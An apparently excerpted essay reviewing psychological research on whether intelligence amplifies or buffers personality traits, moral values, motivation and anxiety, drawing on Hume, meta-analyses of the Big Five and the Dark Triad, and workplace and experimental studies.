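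In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, part of a treatise published in 1739, Hume denied that reason can oppose desire. Through reasoning we learn how ideas are related and what causes what, but learning that one thing causes another moves us only if we already care about one of them. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would never move him to act. Only an opposing impulse can hold back an impulse, and since reason cannot produce impulses, it cannot restrain them either. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", and added that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

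Hume also had an explanation for why people think reason can overcome passion. Some passions, such as kindness to children or a general desire for good, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. When someone seems to reason himself out of a cruel act, a calm passion has outweighed a violent one. If this is right, cleverness will not reform a person who lacks such calm passions.

But Hume allowed that reasoning can remove a desire that rests on a mistake. A person who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once someone convinces him that it isn't. Many harmful goals also rest on mistakes. An official who persecutes a minority because he believes they are plotting against the state might stop if he learned that there was no plot, whereas one who enjoys persecuting people would look for another excuse. Talmadge is an awkward case, because a good mind ought to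 be able to correct an error like his belief in racial inferiority, and his evidently did not, perhaps because cleverness doesn't reliably correct beliefs that people have reasons to keep.

The premise is therefore most secure for basic ends, meaning things people want for their own sake. Surveys can test whether intelligent people hold different values, and the invented numbers illustrate how large the difference would have to be for them to do less harm. A person with an IQ of 130 achieves 60 per cent of a goal, compared with 40 per cent at an IQ of 100, so they will do less harm only if their goal is less than two thirds as harmful as it would have been at the lower IQ. Even if bad ends are rarer among intelligent people, when two people share the same bad end, the more capable one will tend to do more harm.

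### Bad ends and failures of execution

If more skill helps people achieve their ends more fully, as the argument assumes, then intelligence should amplify cruelty but buffer carelessness. Cruelty is an end, because a cruel person wants someone to suffer, and more skill should help bring that about. Careless people do not want to make mistakes. Their mistakes are failures of execution that get in the way of what they do want, so more skill should help them make fewer mistakes or catch them in time.

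Imagine a manager who wants to make life miserable for an employee he dislikes. If he is not very bright, he may shout at her in front of her colleagues, and the company may dismiss him within a month. A cleverer manager with the same wish finds out what she is afraid of, sets deadlines that look reasonable, and praises her in emails so nobody will believe her complaints. He might keep this up for two years. His intelligence will restrain him only if he uses it to see that he is risking something he values more, or that he dislikes her for something she never did.

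A pharmacist who wants her patients to recover might still misplace a decimal point in 10 of every 1,000 prescriptions. If she is of average intelligence and catches half of these errors, 5 reach patients. If she were twice as careless, 10 would. A more intelligent pharmacist might realise that a tenfold dose makes no sense and catch nine errors in ten, so that only 1 reached a patient, or 2 if she were twice as careless. Doubling the carelessness therefore adds five errors that reach patients for the average pharmacist and one for the more intelligent pharmacist.

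However, the intelligent pharmacist is also more likely to be promoted. Suppose she now writes dosage tables for a whole hospital, where each uncaught slip affects ten patients. Doubling her carelessness would harm ten more people per 1,000 entries, compared with five more for the average pharmacist behind the counter. Her intelligence still reduces the effect of carelessness on the quality of her work, but her carelessness now does more harm in total.

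Impulsiveness is harder to correct than carelessness, because impulsive people often know better at the time. Hume remarked that people often knowingly act against their own interest. He thought strength of mind was the victory of calm passions over violent ones, and nobody achieves that every time. Intelligence may still help a man with a bad temper plan for it while he is calm, for instance by letting an assistant control his social media account. But an impulse also gives him a goal while it lasts. Aristotle says that a clever man whose desires overcome his judgment will achieve what he sets out to do, just as the clever bad man does. Someone who wants to hurt a critic, even if only for ten minutes, will write a more wounding reply if he is clever. Higher intelligence could therefore make impulsiveness more or less damaging, depending on whether it does more to prevent outbursts or to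 make them more harmful.

Other flaws are hard to classify without knowing more about the person. A gambler may be reckless because he loves danger, and intelligence could then help him reach a table with higher stakes. But if he is reckless because he misjudges the odds, intelligence could help him see them correctly. Arrogance is partly a mistaken belief about oneself, so Hume would allow that reasoning can correct it. Yet the gifted boy in the *Republic* becomes arrogant because his gifts attract flatterers, and he then ignores the one person who tells him the truth.

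Psychopathy includes callousness, which removes a reason not to pursue harmful ends, and impulsiveness, which makes it harder to pursue any end for long. Intelligence might amplify the harm from callousness but reduce the harm from impulsiveness. A study of psychopathic offenders that used only a total psychopathy score could then find no interaction with intelligence even if both effects were real.

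## Do intelligent people have different traits and values?

The more common a trait is among intelligent people, the more there is for intelligence to amplify. If nearly all intelligent people were kind and careful, few would have bad traits to amplify. If most of them were schemers, that alone would explain the harm that clever people do, without any amplification. Psychologists have been correlating mental ability with personality for about a century, and on most traits intelligent people turn out to be much like everyone else.

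### The Big Five

The psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones assembled the largest collection of results in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many earlier studies and gives the larger ones more weight. Colom and Shih Ma (2024) report in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* that it covers 1,325 studies from 50 countries. The research in its underlying database, the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*, dates from 1925 to 2013.

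The correlations below come from Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, who corrected them for measurement error. Doubling a correlation gives the average trait score of people with an IQ of 130, in standard deviations from the population mean. The last column converts this score into a percentile, which is the percentage of the population that scores lower.

| Trait | Correlation with general ability | Average standing at an IQ of 130 |
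|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.26 | 70th percentile |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 51st percentile |
| Agreeableness | −0.01 | 49th percentile |
| Extraversion | −0.02 | 48th percentile |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | 44th percentile |

Anglim and colleagues (2022) found similar results in *Personality and intelligence*, a separate meta-analysis of more than 160,000 people. Among the five traits, openness (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09) had the strongest correlations with intelligence.

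The correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness depends on which kind of intelligence is tested. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skills. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of −0.14 between conscientiousness and fluid intelligence, so people who are good at puzzles may be slightly less diligent than average.

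Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2018), in *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, describe two explanations for negative correlations like this one. People who find learning difficult may become more conscientious to make up for it. Or the correlation may come from studying university students. If a university admits people who are either clever or hard-working, the less clever students there will tend to be hard-working, even if the two qualities are unrelated in the population.

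### How small a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. The table also gives two measures that are easier to understand, which assume that ability and the trait both follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Shared variation | Average standing at an IQ of 130 | How often the more intelligent of two people is also higher on the trait |
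|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50th percentile | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 58th percentile | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 66th percentile | 56% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 79th percentile | 63% |

If a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with intelligence, guessing that the more intelligent of two strangers has more of it is barely better than tossing a coin. For this reason, Stankov (2018), in *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits*, treats only correlations above 0.20 as noteworthy. *Of Anchors & Sails*, the book in which Stanek and Ones interpret their results, treats 0.10 as small but possibly consequential, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. Their convention makes more sense for large populations, where a slight tendency affects many people, but Stankov's is more useful for guessing the character of one brilliant person.

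If a trait has a weak correlation of 0.2 with IQ, people with the same IQ still vary on it 98 per cent as much as people in general do. Any large group of very intelligent people will therefore include nearly the usual proportions of careless, anxious and quarrelsome members.

The near-independence of intelligence and traits makes amplification possible, since intelligent people have plenty of bad traits as well as good ones, but it isn't evidence that amplification happens. It does make the test fairer, because a spurious interaction is much less likely for conscientiousness than for openness, which correlates with intelligence.

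### Narrower traits

Each of the Big Five is an average of narrower traits, called facets, and some facets correlate with intelligence more strongly than the broad traits do. According to Colom and Shih Ma, one large meta-analysis found that the broad traits together correlated with intelligence at 0.22 and the facets at 0.40. Squaring those figures shows that the broad traits account for about 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence and the facets for 16 per cent.

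Stanek and Ones found that general ability correlates at 0.40 with the "ideas" facet of openness, an interest in abstract thinking, but hardly at all with fantasy (0.08) or an interest in art and beauty (0.06). Intelligent people's openness is therefore mostly a liking for intellectual work, which may help with achievement but does not make anyone a better or worse person.

Some results for more moral-sounding traits are much less impressive without one survey. Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960, supplied about 355,000 of the 358,000 people in the analysis of compassion. Stanek and Ones (2023) repeated their calculations without it in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*.

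| Facet | Correlation, all studies | Correlation without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Industriousness | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Uneven temper | −0.29 | −0.08 |
| Activity | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The survey's results might be right, since it was far larger than the other 16 studies of compassion, which had only about 3,000 participants in total. But they came from teenagers of one generation answering one questionnaire, and the other studies do not confirm that intelligent people are more compassionate. For industriousness, the correlation of 0.13 is a safer estimate than 0.32. It would put people with an IQ of 130 at about the 60th percentile for industriousness, on average.

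Intelligent people think slightly better of themselves than less intelligent people do. Stanek and Ones found that ability correlated at −0.13 with modesty and, even without the Project Talent data, at 0.15 with self-esteem. This doesn't refute Singal's suggestion that people with higher IQs are probably better at understanding their own limits, because someone can have a high and accurate opinion of their abilities and still know what they don't know. Ability correlated at −0.11 with a scale of grandiosity and intimidation, which comes closer to measuring arrogance, though only about 4,200 people had taken it.

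Some psychologists combine the desirable ends of many traits, such as calmness, friendliness and reliability, into a "general factor of personality". It correlates with general ability at 0.36, but results vary so much between studies that Stanek and Ones expect most true values to fall between −0.03 and 0.76. Its correlation with fluid intelligence is −0.05. The positive correlation with general ability might mean that intelligent people have better characters, but they may also be better at seeing which answers on a questionnaire make a good impression.

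The correlations with anxiety and low mood are also hard to interpret, because both could lower people's test scores. Test anxiety correlates with general ability at −0.20, but nervousness may itself make people do worse on an IQ test. In a sample of 365 German adults, Rammstedt and colleagues found that the link between emotional stability and crystallized intelligence was mainly due to the anxiety facet, and they suspected that test anxiety explained it. Depression correlates with ability at −0.18, and it could lower scores by impairing concentration. Whichever way the causes run, these average correlations don't support the idea that intelligent people in general are unusually troubled.

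### The Dark Triad

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) found that intelligence was almost uncorrelated with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy (average correlations between −0.05 and 0.03). It covered 48 samples with 10,313 participants, leaving out prisoners and psychiatric patients. The results fit neither of two opposite hypotheses about intelligence and exploitative people. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people can treat others badly because they are better at avoiding the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't get what they want in more respectable ways.

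*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later paper by the psychologist Moritz Michels (2022), also included studies of offenders. It found that intelligence had a correlation of 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, based on fewer than 3,000 people each, and −0.075 with psychopathy, based on about 34,000. The negative correlation came from the impulsive living and criminality that are part of psychopathy, while superficial charm and grandiosity had no relation to intelligence. People with lower intelligence scores are more likely to commit crimes, which may account for much of this.

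When Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.32, but most of the studies taken separately had shown correlations of around −0.1. Michels suggested that each sample might have been too narrow to reveal the full relation. But pooling can also create a correlation. If patients in one hospital have low IQs and high psychopathy scores, and people in another sample have neither, combining them will make the traits look related even if they are unrelated within each group. Michels put more trust in the larger analysis.

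Even a correlation of −0.075 makes some difference at the extremes. If psychopathy scores followed a bell curve, about 22 in 1,000 people with an IQ of 100 would score more than two SDs above average, compared with about 16 in 1,000 at an IQ of 130. In the invented example from the philosophical argument, a person with an IQ of 130 did 1.5 times as much harm as an average person with the same goal. With these numbers, the 16 intelligent psychopaths would do about as much harm in total as the 22 of average intelligence, so comparing only the totals would miss that each intelligent psychopath did more harm.

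Most studies of Machiavellianism and narcissism ask people to describe themselves, and clever manipulators have good reason not to admit that they manipulate others. O'Boyle and colleagues recommended ratings by people who know the person being studied. If the cleverest manipulators hide their habits best, the true correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism is somewhat higher than the one measured with questionnaires. This is less of a problem for psychopathy, because most of the psychopathy studies Michels used relied on a checklist that a trained assessor completes.

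### Moral values and helpful behavior

Surveys give little sign that intelligent people have much better goals than others. If they did, the argument that intelligence can serve any goal would be less worrying. In Stankov's data from several countries, scores on a number-series test had a correlation of −0.01 with support for moral principles that help people live together, −0.20 with religiosity, and −0.17 with "nastiness", the acceptance of violence and of dubious means to selfish goals. The last correlation would put people two standard deviations above average on the test at about the 37th percentile for nastiness.

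PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* describes an Australian survey of more than 15,000 people, in which those with higher ability tended to care more about independence and the welfare of people close to them. These associations were all weak and came from the knowledge part of the ability test. People who did better on the reasoning part differed only in caring less about security and tradition.

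For *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) gave 1,320 people in Britain an ability test and a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (that people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. People who scored higher on the ability test endorsed all six less strongly. This pattern appeared in both studies, and the researchers had registered their predictions for the second in advance.

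This might mean that intelligent people care less about right and wrong. It might also mean that they distrust strong moral intuitions and prefer to work out an answer case by case. A more mundane possibility is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. If less intelligent people do this more often, they will score higher on every moral concern, which is the pattern Zakharin and Bates found.

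People's actions give a different impression from what they endorse. Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched ability scores with government records for 1.2 million Swedes. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports that in this study, one more standard deviation of intelligence raised the likelihood of giving to charity by 40 per cent, of voting by 31 per cent and of owning an environmentally friendly car by 14 per cent. If ten in 100 people of average intelligence gave to charity, 14 in 100 people with an IQ of 115 would.

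Intelligent people also earn more and stay in education longer, so they may find it easier to be generous. Most of the relationship remained when Elinder and Erixson accounted for such differences. Within pairs of twins, too, the twin with the higher score was more likely to give, vote and own such a car. Twins share a home and parents, so family background cannot explain the difference between them, but other differences between the twins could.

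The Swedish study is stronger evidence about conduct than any questionnaire, but it covers only conduct that leaves an official record, which excludes things like being patient with a difficult colleague. Voting and buying a clean car also take some knowledge and planning, so intelligent people might do more of both without having kinder motives.

A British study of trust suggests that the effect of intelligence depends on circumstances. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (Dawson, 2026) analysed a nationally representative sample of 24,140 people. More intelligent people were more likely to say that they trusted others, but the effect was about half as strong among those who had grown up with disadvantages, as PsyPost's *Intelligence makes people more trusting* reports. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* suggests that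 people in harsh surroundings have fewer chances to learn that trusting others is worthwhile. On that explanation, intelligence helps people learn how trustworthy their neighbours are, rather than making them good-natured.

### Prejudice

Older studies found that people with lower cognitive ability were more prejudiced, but those studies mostly asked about groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people. In 2016 the psychologists Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford examined whether the result held for other groups. They used a representative American survey of 5,914 people who took a short vocabulary test and rated how warmly they felt towards a wide range of groups.

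Brandt and Crawford found about as much bias overall among people with high ability scores as among people with low scores, but towards different groups. People with lower scores felt colder towards groups that Americans regard as liberal or unconventional, or whose members did not choose to belong, while people with higher scores felt colder towards groups seen as conservative and conventional and whose members chose to join, such as Christian fundamentalists. Part of the pattern may reflect partisanship.

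Many people would say that disliking someone for their ethnicity is worse than disliking them for opinions they could change, and by that standard the dislikes of more able people are less bad. A cold rating on a survey is also weak evidence of how someone would treat a member of the group. Still, the study undermines the idea that intelligence makes people tolerant in general.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

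Economists study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $4 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $6 and the other player earns nothing. In a single round, defecting pays better whatever the other player does, yet both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

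Now suppose the game is repeated, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one, so it lasts four rounds on average. The other player cooperates until someone cheats, then cheats in every round after that. Cooperating throughout earns $16 on average. Cheating from the start earns $6 in the first round and $2 in each of the remaining three, or $12 in total. A completely selfish player who thinks ahead will therefore cooperate.

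In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos ran games of this kind. They gave participants a reasoning test and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, whose members played only with one another. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The gap came from small differences in how players responded to a partner's last move, which added up over many rounds.

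When the researchers reduced the chance of another round, cooperating paid less and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the invented example, lowering that chance to 50% makes the game last two rounds on average, and cooperating and cheating then both earn $8. If the higher scorers had cooperated out of kindness, they should have continued even when it paid less. The researchers also sorted people by agreeableness, which is closer to kindness, and found that it raised cooperation only temporarily.

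The higher scorers behaved like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges a fair price because it is good for business. So when people deal with each other repeatedly, intelligence may reduce the harm that selfishness does.

### Whether intelligent people have more extreme personalities

Two groups can have the same average on a trait but differ in how many extreme members they have. In 1994 the psychologists Chris Brand, Vincent Egan and Ian Deary proposed that more intelligent people vary more in their personality traits, and that their traits are less closely tied to one another. Psychologists call this the differentiation hypothesis. For example, less intelligent people who are anxious might also tend to be unsociable, whereas among more intelligent people anxiety would be a poorer guide to sociability.

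If a trait varied slightly more among intelligent people, noticeably more of them would be at the extremes. For example, if its SD were 10 per cent larger among people with an IQ of 130, about 35 in 1,000 of them would be more than two SDs above the general average, compared with 23 in 1,000 people overall. The same would be true at the low end. Intelligent people would then include more who are very good and more who are very bad. An observer could easily mistake this for amplification, even if a given amount of callousness did no more damage in a clever person than in anyone else. This is the other reading of Silver's sentence, in which intelligence makes the traits themselves stronger.

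If the hypothesis is right, people at both extremes of a trait should be slightly more intelligent than those in the middle, so a graph of intelligence against the trait should be U-shaped. Rammstedt and colleagues looked for curves of any kind in their German sample and found none for the Big Five or their facets. Michels likewise found that allowing for a curve barely improved the prediction of intelligence from psychopathy, raising the share of variation explained from 10.4 to 11.3 per cent.

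These are weak tests. If the SD were 10 per cent larger at an IQ of 130, the U-shaped curve would be so shallow that a study would need about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Rammstedt and colleagues had 365, and they measured reasoning with only six puzzles.

Direct tests of the hypothesis have given inconsistent results. Early researchers often split a sample into more and less able halves and compared them, which discards people's exact scores. In 2016, Aja Murray, Tom Booth and Dylan Molenaar avoided this with a statistical model in which the spread of each trait can change gradually as ability rises. Misread questions and careless answers can still distort the results. People who answer this way agree with some statements and disagree with others almost at random, so they score near the middle of the scale. If less able people do this more often, their personalities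 will look more moderate than they are, and intelligent people will look more extreme by comparison.

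## Diligence, motivation and anxiety: does ability amplify or buffer them?

Intelligent people have nearly the usual range of good and bad traits, so the force-multiplier claim depends on whether those traits have larger effects in intelligent people than in others. The longest-running research on this question comes from the workplace, and it began with a formula that almost exactly matches Silver's claim about good traits.

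### The formula performance = ability × motivation

The psychologists Norman Maier, in 1955, and Victor Vroom, in 1964, proposed that performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation. Someone with no motivation would achieve nothing, however able, and differences in ability would matter more as people tried harder. Extra effort would also help able people more. The rival view is that ability and motivation add together, so a less able employee can make up the difference with effort.

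Whether ability and motivation multiply or add matters to employers. If they multiply, a company should look for people with plenty of both and aim its bonuses at its most able staff. If they add, it can accept less of one in exchange for more of the other. Textbooks taught that they multiply, and some researchers called this a "well-accepted truism", according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018).

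Direct tests gave less support for an interaction between ability and motivation. In *Ability-personality interactions when predicting job performance*, Sackett, Gruys and Ellingson (1998) searched four datasets, including one from Project A, a large research programme on American soldiers. They used traits such as dependability and the need for achievement to represent motivation, and found no more interactions with ability than chance would produce. Mount, Barrick and Strauss (1999) found no support for an interaction between ability and conscientiousness.

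Van Iddekinge and colleagues tried to settle the matter by pooling data. They left out studies that used conscientiousness to represent motivation, because conscientiousness covers traits like tidiness as well as effort. Of the more than 3,000 studies they checked, 57 seemed suitable. None of these had published all the figures needed to calculate the interaction, so they asked the researchers for their data. This gave them 40 samples with 8,507 people, who were doing their jobs, training for them or performing simulated work in a laboratory.

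Ability accounted for 60.1 per cent of the variance in performance that the full equation explained, motivation for 30.5 per cent and the interaction between them for 9.4 per cent. Adding the interaction raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.56 to 0.58.

Even 9.4 per cent is probably too high. In a sample of 200 people, chance makes an interaction appear to explain about 0.4 per cent of the differences in performance, or roughly 3 per cent of what ability and motivation typically explained before corrections. The interaction was larger in small samples, as we would expect if chance contributed to it. Its share was also larger in published studies (12.2 per cent) than in unpublished ones (2.0 per cent).

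The 9.4 per cent also counts interactions in both directions. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had 67 separate analyses in which they could compare people with low and high motivation. Ability mattered noticeably more at high motivation in 23 of them and noticeably less in 17, with little difference in the other 27. The averages therefore hardly change with motivation:

| Setting | Effect of one more SD of ability on performance, in SDs, at low / average / high motivation |
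|---|---|
| All samples | 0.22 / 0.24 / 0.25 |
| On the job | 0.12 / 0.14 / 0.15 |
| In training | 0.22 / 0.24 / 0.26 |
| Simulated work in a laboratory | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.34 |

The same figures also show how much motivation matters at different levels of ability. On average, one more SD of motivation raised performance by about 0.20 SDs. The change in the top row of the table implies a gain of about 0.23 SDs for someone two SDs above average in ability and 0.17 SDs for someone two SDs below. Ability therefore amplifies the effect of motivation, but a manager would be unlikely to notice the difference.

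Critics of the meta-analysis argued that ability and motivation must multiply each other's effects, whatever the regressions show. They imagined the muscular actor Dwayne Johnson and the much slighter Jim Parsons, each with a barbell to lift. Johnson's strength makes no difference if both men would rather play video games, and wanting to lift the barbell makes no difference if both are paralysed. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues replied in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* (2021) that no real organisation has such employees, because it would not hire people with no ability for the work, and those with no motivation tend to quit or get fired.

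Some algebra shows how both sides could be right. Suppose performance is exactly ability times motivation, and the average person is $k$ SDs above zero on each. If $g$ and $m$ are a person's distances from the average, then

$$(k+g)(k+m) = k^2 + k\,g + k\,m + g\,m$$

If $k$ is 16, one more SD of ability adds 15 units of performance at low motivation and 17 at high motivation, nearly the same ratio as the 0.22 and 0.25 in the table. Motivation would vary this little if employees averaged 40 hours of real effort a week and two thirds of them put in between 37.5 and 42.5. Measurement error hides part of any interaction, so the true range could be somewhat wider. So the formula may be correct for someone who barely tries but of little use for comparing ordinary employees. It could matter more for people whose drive is far outside the normal range, but these samples can't show whether it does.

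Van Iddekinge and colleagues also repeated their tests using the method their critics preferred, and found no significant interaction in 90 per cent of them. This doesn't rule out a slight interaction, because most of the samples were too small to detect one. The average effects in the table are better evidence.

### Learning at school and in the wine trade

Effort might help able people more when the task is learning, because fast learners get more out of every hour. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) combined 74 studies with 80,145 participants. Intelligence and motivation together explained 24 per cent of the differences in achievement. About two thirds of that was due to intelligence alone, a sixth was due to motivation alone, and the remaining sixth could not be assigned to either. These figures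 describe separate effects, so they don't show whether motivation makes more difference for more intelligent students.

Studies of students that did test for an interaction have had mixed results. *The Interaction between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability*, a review of this work by Harris-Watson, Kung and colleagues, lists Bergold and Steinmayr's *Personality and intelligence interact in the prediction of academic achievement* (2018) among the studies that found an interaction between intelligence and conscientiousness. It also cites a 2011 study by Beaujean and colleagues in which conscientiousness helped less able students more, which fits buffering. However, buffering in school marks may just reflect the ceiling on marks.

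In Buckingham (2012), 100 people took a short intelligence test and a questionnaire that measures psychoticism, a mixture of hostility, impulsiveness and disregard for convention. Higher psychoticism went with a smaller vocabulary among people who were weak at visual puzzles, but with a larger one among people who were good at them. Perhaps unconventional people educate themselves if they find learning easy and give up if they don't. Because the relationship reverses direction, this crossover interaction would remain if the scores were rescaled, but a sample of 100 is too small to give much confidence in the result.

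A study of wine knowledge provides a clearer case of amplification. Krolo and Bates (2026), in *Bright people know more about wine*, chose the subject because schools do not teach it and few people gain anything from knowing it. They gave 525 people an intelligence test and 68 multiple-choice questions, such as which country is known for Malbec, adapted from study materials for a professional wine qualification. The average score was 24.5, compared with 17 expected from guessing. Each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with about two more correct answers.

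The researchers also found that intelligence mattered more for people who had worked with wine. If they standardised the scores before multiplying them, as researchers usually do, an extra SD of IQ went with about 1.7 more correct answers among people who had never worked in the trade and more than four among those at the middle of three levels of experience. People who preferred wine to beer or to no alcohol also knew more about it, but intelligence did not matter detectably more among them.

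Krolo explained this in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *People with higher IQ scores tend to know more about wine*, by saying he thought a "structured, obligation-bearing environment multiplies ability", whereas drinking for pleasure only adds to what a person knows. A wine waiter has to learn the list, and an intelligent one will learn it faster, but someone who drinks wine at home can do so for decades without reading the label.

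The evidence for this contrast is limited. Only 62 participants had any experience in the trade, and 42 of them had waited tables, so the interaction depends on a small group. Krolo and Bates asked what people mostly drank, but not how much they drank or how curious they were about it. They also did not test whether the two interactions differed.

The result also fits the formula's algebra. Employees' motivation is rarely near zero, but most participants in the wine study had no professional exposure. Someone who has never come across a fact can't know it, however intelligent they are, so a multiplying effect is much easier to see when the sample includes people with no exposure. A job is a circumstance rather than a trait, but diligence might work the same way, since it also affects how much time a person spends learning.

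### Anxiety, carelessness and rivalry

The best-known evidence for buffering concerns anxiety. In *Cognitive ability as a buffer to neuroticism*, Perkins and Corr (2006) reported the result mentioned earlier, that neuroticism went with worse performance only among less able people. They found this pattern in both 607 people at naval assessment centres and 62 at army ones. Assessors at these centres rate people's performance on demanding tasks. Perkins and Corr suggested that worry takes up mental capacity, and that more intelligent people have enough left over to do the task.

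The interaction explained only 1 per cent of the differences in ratings in the naval sample, but an effect of this size can still matter. If one more SD of neuroticism lowered the rating of someone of average ability by 0.1 SDs, the interaction would double that loss for someone one SD below average in ability and remove it for someone one SD above. The interaction explained 7 per cent in the army sample, but that estimate adds little evidence because a sample of 62 people makes it so imprecise.

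In *Can worriers be winners?*, Perkins and Corr proposed that worrying helps people in work that calls for caution and self-discipline, and they found some support for this in a commercial sample of 68 people. If worry makes people check their work, intelligence might amplify the benefit of anxiety in one job and buffer its harm in another.

Conscientiousness can also make less difference among able people. In 2009, Postlethwaite and colleagues compared 219 employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings of how safely they worked. Among the less able employees, those who were more conscientious worked more safely. The more able employees worked safely whether they were conscientious or not. Including this interaction between ability and conscientiousness improved predictions of safe behavior by an unusually large amount for this kind of research. Such a large improvement in a sample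 of only 219 is a reason to wait for a replication.

Harris-Watson and colleagues tested the same idea with ratings of how well employees did the core tasks of their jobs. Their four samples were 300 managers at a consumer-goods company, 261 workers at a glass manufacturer, 1,413 managers and assistant managers of shops, and 948 junior staff in shops and restaurants. They thought conscientiousness could make up for lower ability because industrious people push themselves to learn the job even if they find it hard, and orderly people follow procedures even if they don't fully understand the reasons for them.

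The results supported buffering in three of the four samples, but only at high levels of conscientiousness. Among the ablest managers at the consumer-goods company, ratings rose with conscientiousness, then fell among roughly the most conscientious 28 per cent. In the two shop and restaurant samples, extra conscientiousness stopped helping the ablest employees once they were among about the most conscientious 10 to 13 per cent. One possible reason is that very conscientious people spend time perfecting work that was already good enough.

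The pattern could reverse at the lower end. The estimates for junior staff imply that ability amplified the benefit of extra conscientiousness for people who had little of it and slightly reduced the benefit for people who already had a lot. A study that fitted a single straight line could easily miss both effects.

The interactions were also small, explaining between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent of the differences in ratings. Harris-Watson and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance in a predicted direction. With ordinary two-tailed tests, only the result for shop managers would have been significant.

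There is also some evidence that intelligence buffers a more plainly harmful trait, narcissism. Kulikowski and Ganzach cite a 2023 study by Gignac and Zajenkowski, *Intelligent grandiose narcissists are less likely to exhibit narcissistic rivalry*. Rivalry is the hostile side of narcissism, which includes belittling other people, wanting them to fail and behaving aggressively towards them. Some people who think they are superior mostly seek admiration instead, and intelligence seems to make that more likely. An intelligent narcissist may see that insulting colleagues is a poor way to impress them. However, rivalry is itself a trait, and the result does not show how much harm it causes in intelligent people who have it.

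### An experiment with an impossible mouse

Nearly all of this evidence comes from observing people at work or in their studies. In *Does Intelligence Buffer or Amplify Personality Effects?*, Shih, Peña and colleagues (2026) tried to produce buffering in an experiment. They recruited 420 psychology students, mostly women, with an average age of 19. Over about three weeks, the students took four reasoning and verbal tests, filled in personality questionnaires and completed a task designed to frustrate them.

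In the task, students used a mouse to trace a straight line, an L, a circle and a star on a screen, but the program swapped left and right. They traced all four shapes three times. The first round had no time limit and no penalty for mistakes. In the second, any slip off the path sent the cursor back to the start while a clock counted down from 90 or 120 seconds. Hardly anyone finished a shape in time, and on average students traced 41 per cent of each one. The third round used the first round's rules. To disguise the purpose, the instructions described the frustrating second round as coordination training.

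The students rated their negative feelings on a five-point scale before and after the task. The average rose from 1.81 to 2.43, so the task did upset people. Based on the earlier evidence for buffering, Shih and colleagues had predicted that neuroticism would increase distress less among abler students, and that conscientiousness would increase persistence less among them. They measured persistence as the share of the frustrating round during which a student kept the cursor moving.

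Neither interaction was significant. The first explained 0.1 per cent of the differences in how much students' feelings changed, and the second explained 0.3 per cent of the differences in persistence.

Shih and colleagues could not rule out buffering because their study was too small. Based on Perkins and Corr's naval study, they expected an interaction that explained about 1 per cent of the differences. With complete data from roughly 350 students, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction only if it explained at least 2.2 per cent. They estimated that an experiment would need 750 to 800 people to detect the 1 per cent effect reliably.

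They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The data did not rule out an effect of 1 per cent for either prediction. A student one SD above average in neuroticism became about 0.1 points more upset on the five-point scale than the average student. The plausible range for the interaction was wide enough that this difference could have disappeared or grown by half among students one SD above average in ability.

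In the test of conscientiousness, conscientious students were no more persistent than others (the correlation was −0.04), so there was no effect for intelligence to buffer. Moving a mouse for a few minutes may have little in common with the steady effort that makes someone a safe worker over several months.

The sample also made buffering harder to detect. Psychology students vary less in ability than the general population. Those who dropped out before the task tended to be more neurotic than those who stayed, so the study lost some of the people in whom buffering would have been easiest to see.

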